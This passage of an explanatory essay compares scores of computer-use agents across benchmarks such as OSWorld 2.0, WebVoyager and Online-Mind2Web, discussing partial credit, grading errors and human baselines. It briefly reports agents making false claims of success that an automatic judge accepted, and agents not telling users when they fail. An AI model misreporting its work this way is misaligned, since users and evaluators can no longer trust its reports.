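The 96.3% score also depends on how the builder set up the grading. If submitting were worth 30% of the points, the same attempt would score 70%. If the checker looked for the details only in submitted claims, the attempt would score 0%.

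OSWorld 2.0 contains a real task much like this one. In the attempt the paper describes, the agent worked through five applications in 493 steps and submitted the claim. It scored 0.76 because it entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left out a few images. That is lower than the score in the imaginary example, where the agent never filed the claim.

Checkpoints can also depend on each other. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) compares three agents on a task to book vaccinations. GPT-5.6 Sol typed the patient's name as "Jennifer" instead of "Jeniffer" in every booking and scored 0.0, apparently for that reason. Claude Opus 4.7 left out one required vaccination and scored 0.4.

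### The design of OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab built its 108 long tasks from steps that depend on each other, rather than from repetitions of the same step. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task, about 48 times the median for the original OSWorld, and about 70% of the tasks take more than an hour. In one, the agent rebuilds a metal bracket in FreeCAD, a design program, from an engineering drawing. In another, it follows a video tutorial to edit a video.

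The 31 self-hosted websites let the lab change a task while the agent works. In a purchasing task, the manager's budget rules are in a team chat when the agent starts. New messages make an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor. An agent that reads the chat only once will fill in the form incorrectly.

The lab also added a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a fixed set of facts about the task. In one task, an application for a student visa document, the financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the program costs $18,000. The agent should notice the shortfall and ask for a new certificate before it submits anything.

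Only ten tasks have messages that change the requirements and six test whether the agent asks the user, so these two features affect few of the scores. Far more tasks require combining facts from several sources (46), working precisely with positions and shapes (45), or finding information that the instruction leaves out (43).

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The grader applies them to the final state, in no fixed order. The lab looked for checkpoints that were too easy to satisfy. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the stops along the way, a driving route would pass. Separate checks test for harmful side effects but don't change the score.

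### The first results

The table shows the results with 500 steps, for each model's best setting. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it and shows how far the agent got, on average, on the tasks it didn't finish:

```
average on unfinished tasks =
  (partial score − completion rate) / (100% − completion rate)
```

| Model | Completion rate | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks | Output tokens per task |
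|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | 150,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | 37,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% | 186,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% | 71,000 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% | 63,000 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% | 29,000 |

These figures don't fit the simple model with 27 independent requirements. If Opus 4.8 had a 55% chance at each checkpoint regardless of the task, it would almost never complete a task. It completes a fifth of them because its successes cluster by task, as the results of repeated runs do.

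XLANG Lab concludes that Claude's advantage over GPT-5.5 lies in turning progress into finished tasks. The evidence is reasonable for Opus 4.8 but weak for Opus 4.7, because without batched actions Opus 4.7 did almost the same as GPT-5.5 on both measures.

### Longer tasks

Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, and the lab sorted the tasks into five groups:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
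|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The completion rate clearly falls as tasks get longer, but the groups are small. An agent with a 10% chance of completing each of the longest tasks would still fail all 17 about one time in six. So the zeros show that these agents rarely finish very long tasks, but don't establish a length beyond which they never do.

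Tasks can be hard for agents for reasons other than length. The lab counted a task as easy for people if it took them less than 30 minutes. It counted a task as easy for agents if five models' average partial score was above 0.7, and hard if it was below 0.3. The published percentages imply that nine tasks were easy for people. Of these, one was easy for agents and four were hard.

Agents have trouble with some short tasks, such as booking a hotel when a pop-up keeps moving. A person closes the pop-up easily, but an agent finds the close button in a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

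### Extra steps and tokens

Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, publishes an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with results for three step budgets. Each cell gives the completion rate and then the partial score:

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% / 46.7% | 13.0% / 49.5% | 13.0% / 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 4.6% / 20.3% | 13.0% / 39.8% | 13.9% / 49.1% |
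| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6% / 20.0% | 6.5% / 35.8% | 8.3% / 41.5% |

Going from 300 to 500 steps raised Opus 4.7's partial score by more than nine points, but the model finished only one more task. Someone who reads only the partial scores would greatly overestimate how much the extra steps helped the user.

Extra tokens seem to have a similar effect. Opus 4.8 produced six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5, and scored 5.3 points higher on partial credit and 7.6 points higher on completion. XLANG Lab estimates that each additional point of completion near the top requires roughly 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens per task, and infers that closing the remaining gap will take disproportionately more tokens.

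That inference is doubtful because it rests on a comparison between different models. Sonnet 4.6 used more tokens than Opus 4.7 and completed fewer than half as many tasks. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Opus 4.8 with 85% fewer output tokens. A better model can evidently reach a given score with far fewer tokens.

### Where the agents fail

XLANG Lab read the trajectories and found that the agents could usually click and write code well enough. They lost track of the task in other ways:

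- **Lost constraints.** Agents forgot required file formats or naming rules, or details they had read hundreds of steps earlier.
- **Missed updates.** In the purchasing task, Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone.
- **Guessing.** In the visa task, weaker agents submitted the application without asking for the missing evidence.
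- **Skipped checks.** Agents submitted work without comparing it with the instructions. In the bracket task, the finished part looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions.

Recovery and repair took up less than 7% of any agent's activity. Dong and colleagues found something similar on shorter tasks, where the most common kind of mistake was failing to notice and respond to feedback.

XLANG Lab's scores don't clearly support its claim that agents score lowest on tasks with hidden or changing information. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on tasks with unstated information and 52.5% on tasks with many items to track, both slightly above its overall average. It did worse on media editing (44.0%) and tutorials (43.2%). Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks with changing requirements, which is above their overall completion rates.

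The lab warns that these scores can mislead, because an agent may fail before it reaches the difficult part of a task. So it also checked in each trajectory whether the agent had reached that part and whether the difficulty had caused the failure. This method is better, but its results for changing requirements are still based on ten tasks.

Some of the failures may be grading errors. GPT-5.5 labeled the attempts, and people checked its labels. The checked labels showed a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the grader recorded in 30% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate and submitted a correct application, but lost points because of how the checker compared values.

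A completion rate that requires every checkpoint is especially sensitive to such errors. If each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejected correct work just 1% of the time, independently, about 24% of perfect attempts would count as incomplete. The same errors would lower the partial score by only one point. Such errors probably explain part of the low completion rates in June, though nobody has measured how much.

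### Checking the 73% and 63% headlines

In August, Simular announced that its agent, Sai, had "achieved a 73% success rate" on OSWorld 2.0. That figure is a partial score, according to a chart caption further down the page, though most readers would take it to mean that Sai finished 73% of the tasks. The next chart puts full completion at 28.25%. The page also mentions that Simular's earlier agent scored 72.6% on the original OSWorld, but that is a completion rate, so it measures something different from Sai's 73%.

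OpenAI's launch post reports a score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol without saying whether it measures partial credit or full completion. The same table lists Opus 4.8 at 54.8%, which matches its partial-credit score in XLANG Lab's paper, where its completion rate is only 20.6%. The 62.6% is therefore a partial-credit score too. Simular reports a completion rate of 23.14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists 27.34%.

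This check works for many announcements. If a table includes an older model whose two scores are public, the reader can see which score the developer used.

The choice of measure can also change which agent scores higher. Simular compared partial-credit scores, 73.0% for Sai and Anthropic's figure of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5. In a run that Steel.dev attributes to Snorkel AI, Opus 5 fully completed 31.4% of the tasks, about three percentage points more than Sai. With 108 tasks, neither gap is large enough to show which agent is better.

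Later results are higher on both measures:

| System | Partial score | Completion rate | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, apparently OSWorld 2.1 |
| Sai | 77.3% | 41.7% | Simular's run on OSWorld 2.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.6% | 39.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
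| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, apparently an earlier release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |

Completion has roughly doubled since June, but some of the increase probably comes from changes to the test. Opus 5 appears twice at maximum effort, with completion rates 13 points apart. The higher rate, 44.33%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108. It matches 43 out of 97, so 11 tasks may be missing from the count. If all 11 were failures, the rate would be 39.8%.

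The available figures for the newest models are partial scores. Steel.dev notes that OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra comes from an offline subset of the benchmark, which *RSIAgent* reports as 82 tasks.

### Grading the steps instead of the result

OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit for what exists at the end of a task, so an agent that does a lot of useful work but fails before producing anything may score 0. *OSWorld-Pro*, which NVIDIA researchers released in September 2026, instead grades subgoals along the way. It has 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, and the agent has to complete a task's earlier subgoals before it can do the later ones.

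Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labeling existing trajectories step by step. The researchers used these labels to test the step-by-step judges described earlier, then had the best one, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade new attempts.

Opus 5 reached 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Despite the focus on subgoals, this is the share of tasks on which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so it is closer to a completion rate than to a partial score. The benchmark reports the share of subgoals separately:

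| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol complete about the same share of tasks, but Opus 5 misses more subgoals in the tasks it fails. It misses five or six on average, compared with roughly two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Opus 5 more often gets stuck early and never reaches the rest. Developers would want to know about this difference, which completion rates alone don't show.

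The small differences between the top scores mean little. With 305 tasks, Opus 5's score has a margin of error of about 5 points. The judge's labels also differed from the human labels on 5.9% of subgoals. If those errors were spread evenly, about 43% of tasks would contain at least one, and a single error can change whether a task counts as complete. The errors probably cluster, so the true share should be lower, but the paper doesn't report how often the judge is right about whether a whole task is complete.

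GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge, ranked four Claude models above itself on whole tasks, which reassured the researchers, who had considered whether it might favor itself. On subgoals, however, the three GPT-5.6 models take the top three places. They may deserve them, but a judge from another company would make the result more convincing.

A subgoal counts as completed if the agent completed it at any step, even if the agent later undid the work. An agent could therefore meet every subgoal and still leave the user with a broken file. The 7.7-point gap between Opus 5's two scores doesn't isolate the effect of grading steps, because OSWorld-Pro also uses more applications and unfamiliar versions of Linux. These differences affect some models far more than others. MiniMax M3 fell from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro.

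### Which measure to report

Two trackers use different measures for OSWorld 2.0. Epoch AI charts the completion rate, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because partial scores distinguish agents better when few tasks are completed. Both choices are defensible because they serve different readers.

Someone who wants to hand over a whole job needs the completion rate. If they have to find and fix one wrong field in a two-hour claim, they may save little time, and they can't tell from a partial score of 96% which field is wrong. The partial score is more useful to a developer whose agent completes 3% of the tasks and who wants to know whether last week's change helped. It can also help someone who plans to review and finish the agent's work, if the unfinished work is easy to pick up. Subgoal grades are mainly for finding where an agent gets stuck.

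A developer who publishes a partial score should also publish the completion rate for the same run and tasks. Without both, readers can't tell an agent that finishes half its tasks and makes no progress on the rest from one that gets halfway through every one.

Benchmark builders could also mark a few checkpoints in each task as essential, such as submitting a claim with the right amount, and report how often an agent meets all of them. An agent that forgot to press Submit would fail, and one that left out an optional image would pass. Builders would have to choose the essential checkpoints before running any agents, so that they couldn't pick the ones their favorite agent already meets.

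## Comparing completion rates from different benchmarks

*Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, January 2025) reports that the model behind Operator, OpenAI's web assistant, completed 87.0% of tasks on WebVoyager, 58.1% on WebArena and 38.1% on OSWorld. All three rates are for the same model, so the 49-point spread comes from the tests. A rival that completed 60% of tasks on OSWorld would have been far ahead of OpenAI's model on that benchmark, even though 60% looks worse than the 87.0% from WebVoyager.

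Benchmarks differ in their tasks, their grading and their protocol, meaning the rules for running the test. OpenAI calls most WebVoyager tasks relatively simple. It had GPT-4o grade them, while programs grade most of WebArena and OSWorld. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) also describes different protocols for the three benchmarks. The model received tips for each website on WebArena, such as which menu contains the sales reports, but only the task on WebVoyager. On OSWorld, OpenAI moved the dock to the other side of the screen, which helped slightly, and told the model not to ask for confirmation.

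Tips like these can matter a lot. In a small trial, OpenAI asked the model to find a London concert hall that met several conditions. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with a plain request and in 8 of 10 when the request gave exact times and mentioned the site's filters.

### How the task mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose that a benchmark contains only easy and hard tasks:

```
completion rate = e × E + (1 − e) × H

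e = share of the tasks that are easy
E = agent's completion rate on easy tasks
H = agent's completion rate on hard tasks
```

Agent A completes 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Agent B completes 80% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones.

| Share of easy tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths | 80% | 74% |
| Two-thirds | 70% | 70% |
| One-third | 45% | 60% |

If A's developer uses the first mix and B's developer uses the last, A's developer will publish a score of 80% and B's will publish 60%. A looks 20 points better, but it would score 15 points lower than B on B's benchmark. Neither developer has made a mistake. A is the better choice only for someone who has easy tasks more than two-thirds of the time.

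Which agent led also depended on which tasks were counted in Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark of live websites. Xue and colleagues sorted its 300 tasks by the number of steps a person needs: 83 are easy (up to 5 steps), 143 medium (6 to 10) and 74 hard (11 or more). Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 led on the easy tasks, completing 90.4% to Operator's 83.1%, but Operator led overall, 61.3% to 56.3%.

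These figures imply that Operator led by about 53% to 43% on the medium and hard tasks together. Claude would have scored higher overall if more than about 57% of the tasks had been easy, instead of 28%. But Claude completed only six more easy tasks than Operator, so that lead could be chance. Claude's settings may also explain some of its weakness on longer tasks. It was limited to 50 steps and ran with its reasoning mode off to save money, while Operator's attempts often produced more than 100 screenshots.

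Successive models from one developer can also change places. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) includes these results:

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 42.2% | 61.4% | Anthropic |
| WebVoyager | 69.4% | 71.4% | Browserbase |
| Online-Mind2Web | 61.0% | 55.0% | Browserbase |
| AndroidWorld | 62.1% | 56.0% | Google DeepMind |

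Only the 19-point gain on OSWorld is clearly larger than chance would produce. Still, the other benchmarks did not all show a gain that large.

### Operator's 87% and 68.6% on WebVoyager

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, March 2026) audits the benchmark behind OpenAI's highest score. Most of the team work at Emergence AI, which has its own web agent. Two people read all 643 tasks and found several reasons why different teams' scores might not be comparable.

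More than 75 tasks include a fixed date, such as a hotel stay in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024. Testers have to replace dates that have passed, and many don't report how they chose the new ones. The new dates affect difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month, so a stay eight months away can take more clicks than one three weeks away.

Each task starts on a particular site, but the instruction doesn't require the agent to stay there. An agent that can't find a suitable vegetarian lasagna recipe on Allrecipes may search the rest of the web.

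About 15% of the tasks ask for well-known facts or ones that a simple search would find, such as the men's 100-meter world record. A model may answer these from memory without using the browser.

Some benchmark tasks have unclear or time-dependent instructions. In one, the instruction is to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, but the agent is only supposed to find one. Another is to find locksmiths that are open now, so the answer depends on when the test runs.

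The web pages an agent sees can depend on where it runs. ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its home page depending on the visitor's country, and European visitors often have to deal with cookie notices. Only three of the 11 published results that Akkil and colleagues compared include the agent's location.

In three of the 11 results, two of them for Agent-E, a CAPTCHA counts as a failure. The other eight are reported without an explanation of how CAPTCHAs were counted.

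The next table shows how much the test varied even though its name stayed the same. The Gemini row comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025).

| Agent | Reported score | Tasks used | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 643 | One person |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.8% | 635 | Automatic |
| Operator | 87% | 608 | Automatic, by GPT-4o |
| Browser Use | 89% | 588 | Automatic, then people rechecked attempts that had not passed |
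| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 88.9% | 559 | Three people, by majority vote |

Browser Use's procedure could only raise its score, because nobody rechecked the passes. Its developers also removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them difficult but possible. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars instead of five.

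Akkil and colleagues list Operator's grading method and number of tasks as unknown, but OpenAI had published both in January 2025. OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks, allowed 200 steps and warned that results from different times "may not be directly comparable."

The revised benchmark has 535 tasks, 35 for each of 14 websites and 45 for search engines. Each task names its website, and a script sets the dates relative to the day of the test. The team replaced tasks that barely needed a browser with harder ones. People graded the attempts using written criteria and agreed with each other 95.9% of the time.

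Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks, including 100% of those on Apple's website and 35% of those on Booking.com. With only 35 tasks per site, neither site's figure is precise, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Someone who wants an agent to find hotels should expect a completion rate closer to 35% than to the 68.6% average.

OpenAI's 87% and the paper's 68.6% come from different tests, so both could be accurate, although the paper presents its figure as a correction. The 35 tasks that OpenAI removed explain little of the gap. Even if Operator had failed all of them, its score on the full set would have been about 82%. The rest must come from some combination of harder tasks, stricter rules, human grading and changes to Operator or the websites. The study can't show how much each contributed, because the researchers didn't also run the old tasks under the new rules.

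### Online-Mind2Web, then and now

Xue and colleagues tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web in 2025, with people grading every attempt. Three of them also appear in the audit's list of WebVoyager scores:

| Agent | WebVoyager, reported by its developer | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |

Browser Use scored slightly higher than Operator on WebVoyager but less than half of Operator's score on Online-Mind2Web. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, scored 30.7% on Online-Mind2Web, about the same as Browser Use. However, the agents had unequal step budgets, and Browser Use, Agent-E and SeeAct had only 25 steps per task.

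The best scores are now close to 100%. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists 97.7% for an agent from the company Hark in August 2026, again with human grading. Yutori's own Navigator n1.5 scored 97.3%, according to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Each agent failed about seven or eight tasks, too few to tell which agent is better.

Careerflow, the benchmark's official human grader, charges developers $3,500 to grade a full set of 300 attempts. It advertises with a quotation from a satisfied customer whose agent reportedly got a perfect score. Independent regrading of some of these attempts would therefore be useful, although lenient grading is unlikely to explain most of a rise from 61% to 98%.

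On HAL, Princeton University's agent leaderboard, the highest score for the same 300 *Online Mind2Web* tasks is only 42.3%. HAL has stopped adding new models, so its results mostly reflect models from 2025. But the models' age doesn't explain the whole gap, because Claude Sonnet 4 scored at most 40.0% on HAL, compared with 61.0% in Browserbase's test.

The harness also changes HAL's ranking. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 42.3% to 36.7% on the *SeeAct* page, but Claude Sonnet 4 leads by 40.0% to 32.0% on the *Browser Use* page.

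### What the tasks explain and what the grading explains

To measure the effect of the tasks, a tester has to keep the grading the same. Browserbase did this when it ran four models on both benchmarks, using one harness and human graders:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 79.9% | 65.7% | 14.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 55.0% | 16.4 points |
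| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.4% | 61.0% | 8.4 points |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 61.0% | 44.3% | 16.7 points |

Changing the tasks therefore lowered these scores by 8 to 17 points. The score of the search-only agent described earlier fell further, from 51% to 22%, also with human grading. On Online-Mind2Web, that agent completed nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

In Google DeepMind's own runs, Gemini scored 88.9% on WebVoyager and 69.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Three people judged each attempt on both benchmarks, so automatic grading can't have caused any of the 20-point gap. But Google had removed 84 tasks from WebVoyager, which may have contributed to it.

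The effect of grading is easiest to see when different graders assess the same attempts. Xue and colleagues did this for all six agents on Online-Mind2Web, using their own judge, WebJudge, with two different models:

| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |

Changing the grader shifted both scores by more than 12 points, about as much as changing the benchmark shifted Browserbase's results. It also changed the gap between the agents, which was 5 points when people graded the tasks and 11 or 12 when WebJudge did.

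Operator's completion rate is about 26 points lower on Online-Mind2Web (61.3%) than on WebVoyager (87%). In Browserbase's test, OpenAI's model scored about 17 points lower when only the tasks changed, which leaves about 9 points for differences in grading and protocol. On this estimate, the change of tasks accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap.

The estimate is shaky because Browserbase tested the model that OpenAI offers to developers, not the Operator product, and tested it months later. Its scores are also much lower than the earlier ones, by 17 points on Online-Mind2Web (44.3% compared with 61.3%). People graded both tests, so something besides the type of grader must have contributed to the difference, such as the harness, blocked websites or changes to the model.

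Browser Use's score fell 59 points, far more than the change of tasks would suggest. Xue and colleagues suspect that WebVoyager's automatic judge inflated the original score by accepting agents' false claims. The removed tasks, the 25-step limit and the rechecking of only the failures probably contributed too.

Browserbase is not a neutral tester. Its *Training & evaluating browser agents* describes a partnership with Google DeepMind to help train and evaluate Gemini models, and Gemini came first in both of Browserbase's tests. The partnership is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but it matters less when comparing one model's scores on the two benchmarks.

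### Claims of human-level performance

People often describe an OSWorld score above 72.36% as better than human. That figure is the completion rate of computer science students who had basic software skills but were new to the programs, so an agent that scores higher completes more of the tasks than capable beginners do. The score is of little use for judging how the agent compares with an accountant who uses spreadsheets every day.

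Xie and colleagues recorded the students' times and results but didn't analyze why they missed 28% of the tasks. Epoch AI assumes that the causes were ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. It found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks after the 2025 repairs. If the original tasks were no better and the students failed every faulty one, such errors would explain at least a third of their misses.

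The students completed about the same share of tasks with every type of software: 73.5% in VS Code and GIMP, 71.8% in office programs and 73.3% for tasks that used several applications. Epoch AI thinks unfamiliar software accounts for many of the longest completion times, but if it were also the main cause of failure, the completion rates would probably vary more. The similar rates fit causes that affect every category, such as unclear wording and strict checkers.

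An agent can beat the students' average completion rate and still do worse than they did at one type of work. Agents' completion rates have varied much more between types of work than the students' did. In 2024, GPT-4o with screenshots and the accessibility tree completed 41.7% of the operating-system tasks but 6.2% of the office tasks.

The comparison also mixes two versions of the benchmark. The students attempted the original tasks in 2024, while recent agents attempt the repaired ones. Repairs that help agents would presumably help people too. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, almost 14 points above the students. If the repairs raised the students' rate by ten points, that lead would shrink to about four.

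Agent S3's 72.6% is weaker evidence still, because its lead was less than one task and it chose among ten attempts.

Human baselines also depend on who the testers are. Zhou and colleagues measured 78.24% on a sample of WebArena tasks, while Xie and colleagues' students completed 88% of another sample. An agent that completed 83% would exceed the first baseline but not the second. In *macOSWorld*, described below, the people who wrote the tasks repeated them a month later and completed them all. A 72% score from beginners and a 100% score from task writers therefore measure different things.

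To show that an agent matches experienced workers, testers would need to give such workers the current version of the tasks, grade both the same way, and check which of the workers' failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark.

### Windows, macOS and Android

Most OSWorld results come from Linux, which few office workers use. Benchmarks for other systems, such as WindowsAgentArena (154 tasks) and AndroidWorld (116 tasks), can usually show only roughly whether an agent's ability carries over, because their tasks are different too. The 43 OSWorld tasks that Xie and colleagues adapted for Windows allow a more direct test because they have counterparts on Linux.

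*macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) tested agents on 202 tasks in 30 Mac applications, 28 of which exist only on macOS. OpenAI's agent completed 33.3% of the main set of tasks in English. Yutori lists a similar score, 31.3%, for OpenAI's model on OSWorld-Verified with a budget of 50 steps. This suggests that much of the agent's ability carried over to unfamiliar programs, but the Mac tasks may have been easier. Small open-source models completed less than 5% of the Mac tasks, and Yang and colleagues conclude that these models need training on macOS.

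The study includes a cleaner test of transfer, because it repeats the same tasks in five languages:

| Agent | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 44.4% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 36.8% | 40.9% |
| OpenAI | 33.3% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 35.1% | 39.2% |

Changing the language of the instructions and menus lowered Claude's score by up to 13 points, and its 11-point lead in English disappeared in Chinese. OpenAI's agent did slightly better in Russian than in English. A score from an English benchmark may therefore be a poor guide for users in other countries, even if they do the same tasks in the same software.

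These are 2025 results, and later agents do much better on Macs. As of June 2026, Yutori lists a score of 73.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. The agent could also use the command line, so the score doesn't show how well it handles Mac menus.

Gains on desktop benchmarks don't always carry over to phone benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored far ahead of its predecessor on OSWorld but six points behind it on AndroidWorld. However, Google had adapted Anthropic's desktop tool for the phone by adding actions such as a long press and telling the model to ignore others. Anthropic might have found a setup that suited its newer model better.

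Training experiments that Epoch AI cites also suggest that skills transfer partially between operating systems. A model trained on two systems did better on the first than a model trained on the first alone. But a model trained only on the first did worse on the second than a model trained on the second.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Browserbase kept the tasks, the day of the test, the harness and the method of grading the same for every model. The rules of the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains Online-Mind2Web, and those of Akkil and colleagues add further safeguards. Together they suggest the following conditions:

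- Every agent attempts the same version of the same tasks, with the same dates and removals.
- On live websites, the agents run on the same day and from the same country.
- Each task names the starting website and whether the agent may leave it. An agent that starts from a search engine may find an easier site.
- All agents get equivalent hints, step budgets and tools.
- One rule covers interruptions. Akkil and colleagues let a person solve a CAPTCHA and allow a retry after an outage, but never after the agent's own mistake.
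- The same graders assess every attempt, including those that an automatic judge has already passed.
- The testers publish the result for each task.

Publishing results for each task helps teams that can't afford to run a full benchmark. The OSU group releases its human grades for each task, so a team that runs only 100 of the 300 tasks can compare its agent with others on those same 100.

Published scores rarely meet all these conditions. A reader who knows only that one agent scored 80% on one benchmark and another scored 60% on a different one cannot tell which agent is better. Often, though, the reader knows enough to draw some conclusion.

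When two teams have removed different tasks from a benchmark, a reader can calculate the range of possible scores on the full set. Gemini passed about 497 of the 559 WebVoyager tasks that Google kept. Its score on all 643 would be 77% if it failed the other 84 and 90% if it passed them. The same calculation for Operator gives 82% to 88%. The ranges overlap, so Gemini's reported two-point lead doesn't show that it was better, even before allowing for the different graders.

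Agents tested on two benchmarks can help compare scores between them. All four models in Browserbase's test scored lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager, so 70% on Online-Mind2Web is probably a better result than 75% on WebVoyager under similar conditions. This method works only for small differences in score, and only if the agents tested on both benchmarks resemble the ones being compared.

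If one agent leads another by a wide margin on several benchmarks run by unconnected testers, it is probably better at the kinds of tasks those benchmarks share.

Results by website or difficulty are more useful to someone with a particular job in mind, who can put their own mix of tasks into the formula at the start of this section. For someone who needs an agent to make hotel reservations, Operator's 35% on Booking.com was more relevant than 87% or 68.6%.

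## What a pass leaves out: time, cost, side effects and false reports

Two of the agents that Artificial Analysis tested on office work in a browser scored 98%. GPT-6.1 Terra took about 1.9 minutes and cost $0.17 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 took about 7.8 minutes and cost $2.90. For a company with 1,000 such tasks a month, that is the difference between $170 and $2,900. (The times are estimates based on how much text each model produces, so they leave out waiting for pages to load.)

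Agents with the same score can also differ in what else they change on the computer and whether they tell the user when they have failed.

### Counting steps: OSWorld-Human

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) examined why the agents of that time were slow. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a typical user less than 30 seconds. The researchers timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks. It spent between 75% and 94% of the time on calls to the language model to plan the next action and review the last one. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the agent sent the model the whole history of the attempt at every step.

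To measure wasted steps, two graduate students wrote out the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. They then carried out every sequence by hand to confirm that the checker passed it. They used keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoided scripts. Their efficiency score reduces the credit for a completed task if the agent took more steps than the human sequence:

```
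efficiency score = (r1 × h1/a1 + ... + rN × hN/aN) / N × 100%

ri = 1 if the agent completed task i, otherwise 0
hi = steps in the human sequence
ai = steps the agent took
N  = number of tasks
```

An agent that completes a six-step task in 12 steps earns half the credit. A separate score penalizes slow failures by the share of the step budget they use.

The researchers counted the human steps in two ways. In the single count, every action is a step. In the grouped count, several actions are one step if a person could do them all from the same screenshot, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. An average spreadsheet task takes 13.6 steps by the single count and 5.9 by the grouped count.

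| Agent | Completion rate | Efficiency, single | Efficiency, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% |
| InfantAgent | 35.3% | 13.3% | 8.2% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

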